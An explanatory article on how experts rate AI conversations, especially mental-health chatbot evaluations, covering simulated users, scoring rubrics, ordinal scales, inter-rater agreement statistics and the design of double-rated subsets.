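# Expert ratings of AI conversations: ordinal scales, double-rated subsets and agreement between raters

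## Why experts rate simulated AI conversations

Expert rating is a way of evaluating chatbots in which clinicians, behavioural scientists or similar specialists read conversations between an AI system and a user and score each one on short ordered scales, often from 1 to 5. Researchers use it mostly for systems that give mental-health support, coach people on their health or conduct psychiatric interviews, because these conversations can go well or badly but have no correct reply to check against. In much of this work the conversations are simulated, meaning that a second language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) plays the user. Experts' time is expensive, so researchers usually give only some of the conversations to more than one expert and assume that the agreement they find there holds for the rest.

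### The simulated user

VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal, is a typical case. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built the test at Spring Health, a mental-health company, from 100 personas, each with an age, a recent trigger, a level of suicide risk and a degree of willingness to talk about it. Thirty have high risk, thirty medium, thirty low, and ten, the control group, none. A language model plays one persona in a conversation of up to 30 turns with the chatbot under test. The team had to correct this simulated user, which at first wrote polished messages several paragraphs long, thanked the chatbot profusely and sometimes put its state of mind between asterisks. They also told it to end the conversation once it expected nothing more useful, and many simulated users then left in apparent frustration.

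Simulated users can respond to what the chatbot has just written, which a fixed script cannot do, though a script would be simpler. Belli and colleagues point out that having people play the users raises ethical questions, costs money and does not scale. Single test questions miss much of the danger, because a person may mention suicidal thoughts only in passing, after many turns, and a reply that is harmless once may do harm if the chatbot keeps repeating it. According to *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), simulation also allows controlled testing without human trials. It is also cheap. In May 2026, Belli and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one provider's model at around $220, including automated scoring.

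Ratings of simulated conversations depend on how well the language model plays the user. Simulated patients can be too cooperative and improve too fast, which makes the system counselling them look better than it is. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated patients with depression, gives this as a reason to evaluate the simulators. Experts therefore often score the simulated user as well. For *DIPSY* (2026), an evaluation of psychiatric interviews conducted by language models, three licensed clinical psychologists in South Korea read 46 interviews, two for each of 23 disorders, and rated how closely the patient resembled a real one on a 1–5 scale.

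Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, similarly asked clinicians to rate the realism of VERA-MH's simulated users from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for how the user presented as someone with mental-health concerns and 3 for how the user communicated, where the main complaint was repetitiveness. The clinicians' impression of how openly the user disclosed distress matched the persona's instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. Belli and colleagues are wary of reading much into the realism scores because clinicians may be most familiar with therapy transcripts, and people are usually more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

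### Scoring without an answer key

A computer can mark a chatbot's arithmetic, but it is much less clear how to mark a reply to someone who writes that their family would be better off without them. The chatbot could ask directly about suicide, give a helpline number, keep the person talking, or do all of these in a particular order. Bentley and colleagues note that no universal standard exists for what it must do. They therefore built a rubric (a written scoring guide) from existing research, advisories by clinical organisations, practice guidelines and comments from clinicians, AI developers and people who had lived with suicidal thoughts. Belli and colleagues expect to revise the rubric as opinion in the field changes.

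A rubric narrows the judgement, but someone still has to decide whether the chatbot's question about safety was clear and direct, or whether its sympathy went so far that it reinforced the user's despair. Researchers therefore ask experts to rate the conversations, and use their scores where other evaluations would use an answer key.

The VERA-MH study is an example of this substitution. Three clinicians independently read 90 simulated conversations, without knowing which chatbot they were reading, and rated each conversation on five dimensions of safety. This gave 450 judgements with three ratings each. The clinicians were unanimous on 336, split two to one on 113, and all differed on one. Because they mostly agreed, Bentley and colleagues could use the majority rating as the reference for measuring an automated rater, a language model that scores with the same rubric.

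In more than a quarter of the cases where two clinicians disagreed, one had chosen the best rating, "Best Practice", and the other "High Potential for Harm". All the clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on its rubric, so clinicians picked at random would probably agree less.

Three clinicians read each of the study's 90 conversations and filled in a 34-item form each time, for a total of 270 readings. Bentley and colleagues capped the conversations at 20 turns or 4,000 words to keep the clinicians' reading time uniform. Generating a few hundred more conversations costs little, but reading them properly takes specialists weeks, and the gap widens with every new model.

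Most projects have people read a sample of the conversations. For *Beyond Prompt* (2026), a study of simulated patients with cognitive impairment, researchers generated 600 dialogues with each simulation method, gave human judges 100 per method, and had all five judges score a common set of 50. An automated rater could read every conversation, but researchers first have to check it against experts. Bentley and colleagues found that their automated rater closely matched the clinicians' consensus, but *PSI-Bench* cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of simulated patients were unreliable or even contradicted the experts.

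### Where double scoring comes from

Psychotherapy researchers faced this problem decades before chatbots. In a trial of a talking therapy, they have to establish whether the therapists delivered that therapy and did so competently, so they record sessions and have trained raters score the recordings.

The standard instrument for rating cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on a patient's patterns of thought and behaviour, goes back to Young and Beck's *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual* (1980). The scale, now better known as the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, covers 11 elements of a session, all of which remain in the Beck Institute's revision, *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale* (2022). Young and Beck's first instruction to raters warns of what they considered the most serious problem, a "halo effect", in which a rater who thinks well of the therapist tends to score everything high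 and one who thinks the session was bad tends to score everything low. To test whether raters agreed, Dobson, Shaw and Vallis (1985), in *Reliability of a measure of the quality of cognitive therapy*, had four experienced raters score 21 videotaped sessions. Schmidt, Strunk and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting How We Assess Therapist Competence in Cognitive Therapy*, were still looking for remedies for low reliability. They found that experts who departed from the consensus about specific things a therapist did also gave more discrepant competence scores, which suggests that some disagreement about quality starts as disagreement about what happened in the session.

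Motivational interviewing, a style of counselling common in work on drinking, smoking and diet, has its own rating instruments. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change. Miller, Moyers and colleagues (2008), in *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)*, date their method of judging taped sessions to 1997. *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* reports that the MISC had more than 30 variables and was expensive to use. A simpler instrument followed, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015) open *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* with the question the MITI is meant to answer: "How well or poorly is a clinician using motivational interviewing?" The rater listens to a random 20-minute segment, gives four overall scores from 1 to 5, including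 one for empathy, and counts particular behaviours such as questions.

Researchers routinely score a share of the sessions twice when they use these instruments. Channon, Bekkers and colleagues (2016), in *Motivational interviewing competencies among UK family nurse partnership nurses*, did so with 20% of their recordings of home visits to young mothers. In a trial with health-care workers who drank a lot of sugary drinks, Fornell-Villalobos, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Motivational Workplace Intervention to Reduce Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Consumption*, scored a random 41 of the 199 available recordings and scored 8 of those again. They justify the one-fifth share by precedent. The larger trial in *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics* had 2,269 sessions available. Trained clinicians rated 251 of them for competence, and an outside expert rated 30 of the 251 a second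 time. Double scoring therefore covered about 4% of the available recordings in the sugary-drinks trial and just over 1% of the available sessions in the epilepsy trial.

Researchers have since applied these instruments to AI with few changes. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, used the MITI to compare ten language models with an addiction psychiatrist. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist both coded 100 of the transcripts, and their agreement was good to excellent except on rare behaviours. The client's lines were fixed, and each model wrote the next therapist line without being shown its own earlier ones. This kept the comparison clean, but the client could not react to what a model wrote. Simulated users can react, but there are doubts about how realistic they are.

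### Agreement, reliability and validity

Readers of expert ratings want to know how good the AI system is, but they also need to know whether another expert would have given the same scores. These two questions are easy to confuse. Two experts can agree completely that a chatbot is dangerous, so high agreement doesn't show that a system is good. A high average, such as 4.2 out of 5, means little if another expert would have given 2.8.

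Agreement means that the experts gave the same scores. Reliability means that the scores distinguish good conversations from bad ones despite differences between the experts. Validity means that the scores measure the quality they are supposed to measure.

In an invented example, a simulated user hints at suicidal thoughts in three conversations, and experts score how well the chatbot handled the risk, with 5 the best score. Raters 1 and 2 share one understanding of the task, and raters 3 and 4 share another.

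| Conversation | What the chatbot does | Raters 1 and 2 | Raters 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misses the hint and chats on warmly | 4 and 4 | 5 and 4 |
| B | Gives a helpline number, asks nothing | 4 and 4 | 3 and 2 |
| C | Asks directly about suicide and guides the user to human help, in a brisk tone | 4 and 4 | 2 and 1 |

Raters 1 and 2 agree perfectly, but their scores are unreliable because they don't distinguish conversation A from conversation C. Raters 3 and 4 never give the same score, because rater 4 is always a point stricter. Their scores are still fairly reliable, since both raters put the conversations in the same order with clear gaps between them. But that order is backwards, because both rewarded warmth and ignored the handling of risk. No statistic calculated from their scores could reveal this. Finding the error requires comparing the scores with outside evidence or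 reading the conversations.

If the three conversations really had been equally good, the row of fours would have been right, but a measure of reliability could not have shown it because there were no differences in quality to detect. This happens in practice. In *Objective coding of content and techniques in workplace-based supervision of an EBT*, several coders scored 105 of 438 recordings of supervision sessions with excellent reliability overall, but reliability was poor for two of the 29 items, both of which concerned things that seldom occurred in the recordings.

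Experts who rate real therapists can also agree on whether a session passes but differ a good deal on how good it was. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, training consultants all rated the same 15 sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. For 93% of the sessions, they agreed on whether the score reached the competence threshold of 40 points. But the reliability of their scores, measured by the intraclass correlation, was only 0.61. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between sessions.

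Validity is the hardest of the three to establish, and it is not well established for the older instruments either. Moyers and colleagues state that the MITI's thresholds for competent practice rest on expert opinion and lack validity data. *The quality of research exploring in session measures of CBT competence*, a systematic review, reports that studies linking competence in cognitive behavioural therapy to patients' outcomes have given inconsistent results, and suggests poor reliability as one possible explanation. This is plausible, because a real link between competence and recovery would be hard to see if scores depended heavily on who did the rating. Scores must be reliable to be usefully valid, but raters can agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing, as raters 3 and 4 did.

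Published studies compare experts' ratings in three ways. Percentage agreement is the share of conversations to which two experts gave the same score, or scores no more than a point apart. The difference between two experts' average scores on the same conversations shows whether one consistently scores higher. Chance-corrected coefficients, such as kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, compare the experts' agreement with the agreement expected if they had assigned scores without regard to content. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance.

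The choice between percentage agreement and kappa can change the impression a study gives. In *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, two coders marked where clients argued against changing. Over the 12 sessions both coded, their percentage agreement was 96.67% but their kappa was 0.65, probably because such remarks were rare and the coders were mostly agreeing that they were absent.

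## What a score on the scale means

An ordinal scale only puts expert ratings in order. A 4 is better than a 3, but nobody has established by how much, or whether the step from 4 to 5 is the same size. Any other numbers in the same order would therefore record the ratings equally well, as Williams (2021) explains in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, using the measurement levels that the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in 1946. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that a 1–5 scale could be numbered 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information.

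A score of 4 gets its meaning from the wording that accompanies it. On some scales, raters mark how strongly they agree with a statement. On others, each score has an anchor, a written description of what a conversation must contain to receive that score.

### Statements and anchors

Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of scale in *AI-Simulated Clinical Consultations*. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model when the study appeared) play both doctor and patient in four paediatric consultations taken from practice versions of a medical-school exam: a mother worried about the MMR vaccine, a baby with meningitis, a child with a harmless heart murmur and a teenager who had harmed herself. Three paediatric consultants and three patient volunteers read the transcripts.

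The published items, *Evaluation Criteria*, include one on empathy: "The doctor displayed appropriate empathy and consideration towards the patient." Raters chose one of five answers from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". This is a Likert-type item, a single question with a short ordered set of answers. (Strictly, a Likert scale is a group of such items on one subject, whose scores researchers add up or average.) For communication, raters chose among four grades with anchors, which are descriptions of what a grade means. A "Poor" doctor misses obvious cues from the patient or responds badly to them, an "Average" one responds to some cues but not effectively, and a "Good" one responds effectively, is easy to understand and puts the patient at ease.

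A rating of "Agree" on the empathy item records the rater's opinion but not what the doctor did to earn it. "Neutral" is even less informative, since it could mean that the doctor showed middling empathy or that the rater couldn't decide. If the scale has anchors, which describe the behavior each score requires, two raters who differ can go back to the transcript and argue about whether the doctor picked up a particular cue.

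The communication anchors combine several qualities, so a doctor who responds to every cue but uses heavy jargon fits "Good" for one quality and "Average" for another. The "Average" anchor also lists self-consciousness as a deficiency, which makes sense for a medical student but little sense for a chatbot.

Anchors don't guarantee agreement either. The study's overall grade had five anchored points, from "Clear fail" to "Excellent Pass". At least two of the three consultants gave the same grade to each of the vaccine, meningitis and heart-murmur consultations, but the self-harm consultation got one borderline, one clear pass and one clear fail. In the self-harm consultation, the simulated doctor had not asked about drugs or sexual relationships, which the standard method for taking a teenager's history requires, and the consultants may have differed on how much that omission mattered. By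 contrast, 20 of the 24 ratings on the empathy statement were "Agree" or "Strongly Agree". This comparison can't show whether statements work better than anchors, because empathy and overall competence are different things to judge and there were only four consultations.

### What the rater reads and how they can answer

A score can apply to one reply or to a whole conversation. *Mind Companion* (2026), a study of an AI psychotherapy agent, had eleven mental-health professionals rate single replies. Each read ten pairs, with one reply from a human therapist and the other from GPT-5.2. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested chatbots on users with delusions. Its automated rater received the earlier turns as background but was told to score only the last exchange. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) had two practitioners score complete ten-turn sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Rating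 Scale, because the scale was designed for sessions.

Scores for single replies show where a chatbot went wrong, but not that it asked about suicide eight turns too late. A score for the whole conversation can reflect that delay, but the rater must decide how much one dangerous reply counts against nine good ones. Two experts could agree about all ten replies and still give the conversation a 2 and a 4, unless the scale's anchors define how to weigh the replies.

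The number of points matters too, though most of the recent evidence concerns automated raters and texts other than clinical conversations. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and human and model scores matched best on 0–5. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports mixed results. When models scored the sentiment of a text, three-point scales gave the weakest correlations with human labels (0.87 to 0.90). When they scored political leaning, average F1, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false ones, fell from 0.58 with three points to 0.48 with 21. The human labels for political leaning had three categories, though, which probably favoured the three-point scale. It seems unlikely that one number of points is best for every question, and these results would need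 testing with clinicians before being applied to them.

A scale also needs a way to handle questions that don't apply. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025, revised August 2026), Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues had 15 counselling experts rate 18 Japanese-language sessions between an AI counsellor and an AI client. One measure was how well the counsellor softened "sustain talk", the client's arguments for staying as they are. If the client never argues that way, the counsellor has nothing to soften. Kiuchi and colleagues acknowledge that such measures can be interpreted only if the simulated clients show enough resistance, but the experts gave every session a score.

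Other studies give the lowest score when a skill or task is absent. The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale gives 0 to an absent skill. Saggar and colleagues also had clinicians mark specific tasks, such as explaining a treatment, and the lowest of the three marks was "Not attempted or Poor", so a doctor who never mentioned the treatment and one who explained it badly got the same mark. Yes-or-no safety flags are also ambiguous. If nobody flags a chatbot for failing to address a crisis, either it handled the crisis or there wasn't one. A "not applicable" option separates these cases, but experts may disagree about when it applies, and then their average scores no longer cover the same conversations.

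Researchers must also choose between one overall score and several dimensions. This choice can change how closely automated raters appear to agree with experts, as it did for the sessions that Kiuchi and colleagues studied. Claude Opus 4.8, one of four automated raters, came within 0.1 points of the expert average on drawing out the client's reasons for change and on partnership. On overall quality, it scored the same sessions 1.17 points higher than the experts did, and the other three automated raters were further off, by up to 1.93 points. The experts evidently saw something in these sessions that lowered their overall scores and that the separate scores captured only in part.

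Scoring each dimension separately also shows where the experts disagree. The two practitioners in *TherapyGym* had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for pacing but only 0.23 for guided discovery (helping patients reach their own conclusions through questions). A single score would have hidden that difference. But eleven scores take longer to give than one, and the halo effect that Young and Beck warned of can make all eleven reflect a single impression.

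### Blinding and practice

Experts who know which company's model they are reading may let its reputation affect their scores, so most careful studies hide the name. Kiuchi and colleagues labelled their three AI counsellors Moon, Star and Sun, but they kept the same labels throughout, so an expert who rated several sets could have come to expect good sessions from Moon. New labels for each set would have avoided this. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), three psychologists rated 27 sessions led by people and 27 led by a language model without being told which were which. Even with this kind of blinding, a clinician who has read a lot of chatbot prose can probably recognise the model's sessions by their style.

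Raters should not see an automated rater's scores either. For *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators independently labelled psychological defence mechanisms in 200 supportive dialogues and reached a kappa of 0.639. Both started from the same labels suggested by a software tool, which could have made their own labels more alike and raised the kappa.

Many teams calibrate their raters before the main rating by having them score a few conversations alone, compare results and discuss their disagreements. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes a typical procedure for conversations with a voice assistant. Three annotators each scored the same five sessions on eight dimensions, met with a moderator to agree on how to read the ambiguous parts of the rubric, and then scored 209 sessions. They did not change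 the anchors and kept only informal notes of what they had agreed, so another team using the same written rubric would not be using quite the same scale.

Practice often raises agreement, but not steadily. The two annotators of defence mechanisms held four practice rounds of ten dialogues each, with a discussion after every round. Their kappa fell from 0.496 to 0.426 after the team simplified its procedure, then rose to 0.642 and 0.667. Each round used only ten dialogues, so some of the changes may reflect easier or harder material, but the kappa of 0.639 on the full set suggests that most of the gain was real.

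Kiuchi and colleagues chose not to calibrate their raters. In earlier studies, formal training in the motivational-interviewing code they adapted had taken 39 to 40 hours, and reliability on some dimensions was still only fair afterwards. They judged that training a dedicated team for every new study was not sustainable, so they used the average of 8 to 10 separate expert ratings per session as their standard. This average is closer to how the profession at large would rate a session than calibrated scores are, since those mostly reflect one team's reading of its rubric. Sharing one reading makes calibrated scores more consistent and easier to check against the anchors, but outsiders would probably agree with them less, as with the VERA-MH clinicians.

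### Reverse-worded items in Google's coaching study

On most items a high score is good. Some questionnaires reverse one or two items, so that agreeing is a criticism, partly to catch raters who tick the same column all the way down. Reversal can also produce wrong scores. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) gives an automated rater seven criteria on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The safety criterion is whether the conversation avoids harmful content, but it defines 1 as completely safe and 5 as unsafe. A rater who follows the general scale will give a completely safe conversation a 5, which this criterion defines as unsafe.

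A reversed item probably explains the oddest numbers in *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of AI health coaches. The researchers built five coaching agents on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each of 31 human participants talked to all five agents about a problem such as poor sleep or too much screen time, which gave 155 conversations. After each conversation, the participant rated 19 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six statements came from a questionnaire on chatbot usability, four from one on the working alliance between client and coach, and four from one on motivational interviewing. The other five were about setting specific, measurable goals.

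Three professional health coaches then rated all 155 transcripts on the same statements, and Srinivas and colleagues averaged the coaches' scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the automated rater. The researchers compared the groups using the intraclass correlation. Its estimates can fall below zero, typically when one set of scores tends to go up where the other goes down.

| Statement about the agent | Experts and users | Experts and automated rater | Users and automated rater |
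|---|---|---|---|
| Handled my feedback well | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Had a realistic, engaging personality | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Helped set a clear timeline | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Failed to recognise a lot of my inputs | 0.22 | −0.50 | −0.39 |
| Showed belief in my ability | 0.13 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Helped me feel confident about changing | 0.18 | −0.28 | 0.17 |

The fourth statement in the table is the only one of the 19 that is a criticism, and it has the two most negative values. The likely cause is in the automated rater's instructions. People rated how far they agreed with the statement, whereas the model received an "objective" with a definition and had to give 5 if the conversation met the criteria perfectly and 1 if it failed them completely. Because the objective was about failing to recognise inputs, the model may well have given high scores to agents that recognised them.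 That would reverse its scores relative to those of the experts and users, which fits the table, where experts and users agree weakly with each other and the model disagrees with both. The users seem to have read the item correctly, since those who agreed with it were less satisfied with the conversation overall. If this explanation is right, the −0.50 is almost no evidence about the model's ability to judge, and reversing its scores on that item would turn much of the disagreement into agreement.

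Reversal can't explain the last two rows, because both statements are positive. In those rows, the automated rater and the experts rated different conversations as encouraging. One possibility is that the model gave higher scores for cheerful phrases that the coaches found hollow. Another is that the question doesn't suit an outside reader. "Helped me feel confident" is about the user's feelings, which the experts had to guess from a transcript, so an expert's 4 means the expert thinks the user felt more confident, while a user's 4 is a direct report. Experts and users had an intraclass correlation of only 0.18 on this item. On the motivational-interviewing questionnaire as a whole they reached 0.25, compared with 0.48 to 0.52 on the other three questionnaires.

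### Averaging the scores

Nearly every study of expert ratings reports average scores, but statisticians have argued for decades about whether ordinal ratings should be averaged. An ordinal scale only puts its categories in order, while an average treats the distance from 2 to 3 as equal to the distance from 4 to 5. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) observe that the gap between "completely disagree" and "moderately disagree" may be much smaller in someone's mind than the gap between "moderately disagree" and "moderately agree". In safety ratings, the step from a harmful reply to a poor one is surely bigger than the step from good to excellent.

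In an invented example, experts score 20 conversations with each of two chatbots on a scale whose anchors for 1 and 2 both describe harm to the user.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Share scored 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4.0 | 0% |
| Chatbot B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 4.0 | 20% |

The means are identical, but one conversation in five with chatbot B was harmful. The tie also depends on which numbers are assigned to the points on the scale. If the lowest score counts as 0 instead of 1, chatbot A has the higher mean, 4.0 to 3.85. If the highest counts as 6 instead of 5, B has the higher mean, 4.6 to 4.2. Both changes are consistent with an ordinal scale, which guarantees only the order of its points.

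Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) argue in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* that comparing averages makes sense only when one system has at least as large a share of scores as the other at or below every point on the scale. Here B has the larger share at or below 2 (20% against none), but A has the larger share at or below 4 (80% against 40%). Neither chatbot is simply better, and using ranks instead of averages would not make the comparison meaningful.

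Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that averages can mislead even about which of two groups has the higher underlying mean. They surveyed three leading psychology journals and found that every article analysing Likert data had treated the scores as metric, that is, as evenly spaced quantities. They then demonstrated false differences, missed differences and reversed ones. The alternative they recommend assumes that each conversation has an underlying quality on a continuous line, which thresholds $\tau_1$ to $\tau_4$ cut into five scores. If quality follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of score $k$ is

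$$P(k) = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_k - \mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1} - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\tau_0$ is minus infinity and $\tau_5$ is plus infinity. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so they need not be evenly spaced.

Average scores can rank two chatbots in the opposite order from their mean quality. With thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, a steady chatbot with a mean quality of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets an average score of 4.48. An erratic one with a higher mean quality, 4.8, and a standard deviation of 2 gets only 4.13. The erratic chatbot's best conversations can't score above 5, while its worst ones pull the average down. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. One in eight of the erratic chatbot's conversations would score 1 or 2, so someone choosing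 a chatbot for distressed people would be right to prefer the steady one.

People who defend averages reply that the danger is mostly theoretical. Tests based on means have performed well in simulations even when the data violate their assumptions, and the rank-based alternatives can miss real differences. *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale* analysed an actual survey both ways and reached practically the same conclusions. It attributes this to a large sample and similar distributions, however, and neither is safe to assume with a few dozen conversations and one chatbot that fails rarely but badly.

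The defence is also strongest for sums of many items, such as the total on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, and most of the current dispute is about such sums. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging across items does not solve the problem, and Williams adds that summing ordinal answers makes their distribution smoother without making the steps equal. For single items, Syiem and Velloso report that researchers largely agree on not using metric models, but practice differs. In a sample of 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, they counted 71 analyses of variance, a standard test on means, among 257 tests of its type on ordinal data. *TherapyGym* and the Google study also report averages of 1–5 or 0–6 scores.

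Williams takes a middle position that suits expert ratings fairly well, which is to check whether an analysis's assumptions are plausible for the data and not to rule out averages on principle. An average is easy to read and will seldom mislead when two chatbots have similar spreads of scores. Ordinal models are better founded but need enough conversations to estimate the thresholds, and a set of 20 may contain no 1s. Reporting how many conversations received each score takes one line of a table and requires no assumption about the distances between scores.

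## How the double-rated subset is designed

Scores in a study depend on both the conversations and the experts who read them. Researchers assign conversations to experts before scoring begins, and that assignment determines whether they can later separate the two influences.

### Who reads what

In the most informative design, every rater scores every conversation. For example, suppose raters A and B each score six conversations from 1 to 5.

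| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Rater B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Rater A always scores one point higher than Rater B, and both scored the first three conversations 1.33 points higher on average than the last three. The VERA-MH clinicians worked this way.

The cheapest design gives each conversation to a single rater.

| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
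|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 4 | – | – | – |
| Rater B | – | – | – | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A's average is now 4.33 and B's is 2.00. The complete scores show that one point of this gap comes from A's leniency and 1.33 points come from the conversations, but nobody could work that out from these six scores alone. To see why, write the score that rater $j$ gives to conversation $i$ as

$$x_{ij} = q_i + l_j + e_{ij}$$

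where $q_i$ is the quality of the conversation, $l_j$ is the rater's leniency and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, such as a lapse of attention. If A were a point more lenient and each of A's conversations a point worse, all six scores would stay the same. Collecting more scores in this way doesn't help, because every new conversation adds another unknown quality.

Assigning conversations to the two raters at random helps a little. Their sets should then be about equally good, so a large gap between their average scores probably means that one rater is more lenient. With 100 conversations each and a standard deviation of 1 in the scores, chance alone would seldom produce a gap above 0.28 points. But random assignment doesn't show whether the raters would give the same conversation the same score. And if A reads all of one chatbot's conversations and B reads all of another's, differences between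 the chatbots can't be separated from differences between the raters.

Even careful projects sometimes collect only one rating per item. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how chatbots affect the people who use them, with 809 metrics, each a behaviour to look for in a simulated conversation. Ten internal experts scored how realistic and useful the test scenarios were, from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.97. They gave 87 ratings covering 85 metrics, so at most two metrics got a second rating. A score of 2 could therefore reflect a weak scenario or a strict rater.

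The usual compromise is for raters to share some conversations and divide the rest.

| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | – |
| Rater B | – | – | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A scored both shared conversations one point higher than B did. Adding a point to B's scores for conversations 5 and 6 gives 4 and 2, the same scores A gave them when rating every conversation. Real raters are much less regular, and two shared conversations would be far too few to estimate the difference between two raters.

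With more than two raters, not every pair has to share conversations. If raters A and B share some conversations and B and C share others, researchers can compare A with C through B. But if A shares conversations only with B, and C only with D, researchers can't tell whether a difference between the two pairs' ratings comes from the raters' leniency or the quality of the conversations.

Suppose five raters have time for 40 readings beyond the first reading of each conversation. If all five read the same 10 conversations, every pair of raters has 10 in common. If 40 conversations each get a second reader instead, with the ten possible pairs taking turns, each pair has only four in common, but the overlap covers four times as many conversations. The first design is better for comparing particular raters, and the second is better for seeing how agreement varies across conversations.

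In a hypothetical study, two clinicians, A and B, score 250 simulated conversations for empathy on a scale from 1 to 5. A alone scores 100, B alone scores another 100, and both score the remaining 50. This takes 300 readings, compared with 500 if both scored every conversation.

### Choosing the shared conversations

The 50 shared conversations are useful mainly for estimating how often A and B would have agreed on the other 200 if both had read them. Drawing the 50 at random justifies this estimate, unlike taking the first 50, the clearest transcripts, or the ones a clinician found interesting.

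A random draw can still miss a small group. Ten of VERA-MH's 100 simulated users have no suicide risk, and about 10% of random draws of 20 users would include none of them. Researchers can prevent this by stratifying, which means sorting the conversations into groups and drawing at random within each. A stratified draw of 20 would take six users from each of the three risk levels and two from the group without risk.

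Even then, the subset will contain few examples of anything rare, so some researchers deliberately include more rare cases than a random sample would. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused suggestions to get outside help. A language model coded more than 41,000 replies from 17 chatbots, and a member of the research team checked its coding on a small sample. The team drew 32 replies from each of three groups in which the model had found an uncommon behaviour: admitting the chatbot's limitations, accepting the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot, and advising the user to put anything dangerous out of reach. They added 15 replies at random from the rest and used 11 of the 111 for training. The rater then coded the other 100 without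 seeing the model's codes or the chatbots' names.

The team kept ten kinds of code, on which the human and the model agreed in 901 of 991 judgements. It dropped others, including whether a reply accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot, where chance-corrected agreement was just 0.28. A random sample of 100 replies might have contained too few such cases to reveal the low agreement. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that the sample measures agreement on a set enriched with difficult cases, and that with only one human rater it can't show how well two people would have agreed.

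If raters find the rare cases harder, raw agreement will be lower on a sample enriched with those cases than on the whole collection. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each kind of conversation by how common it is. Suppose that 10% of conversations involve a crisis and that the shared subset has 20 of these and 20 ordinary ones. The raters agree on 10 of the crisis conversations (50%) and 16 of the ordinary ones (80%), which is 65% overall. The weighted agreement is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 80%, or 77%. Both overall figures are worth reporting, but for a safety study the 50% agreement on crisis conversations is probably the most important number.

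The double-rated subset should exclude practice conversations and any others that either rater has discussed, because two raters will naturally agree about a transcript after discussing it.

### Hiding which conversations are shared

Raters may also take more care when they know that someone else is scoring the same conversation. *Reliability assessment of observation data* (Reid, 1970) tested this with trained observers who recorded behaviour. All of them were markedly less accurate when they thought nobody could check their work than when they knew Reid was checking it. Accuracy fell by an average of 25 percentage points, and the drop appeared on the first day without announced checks.

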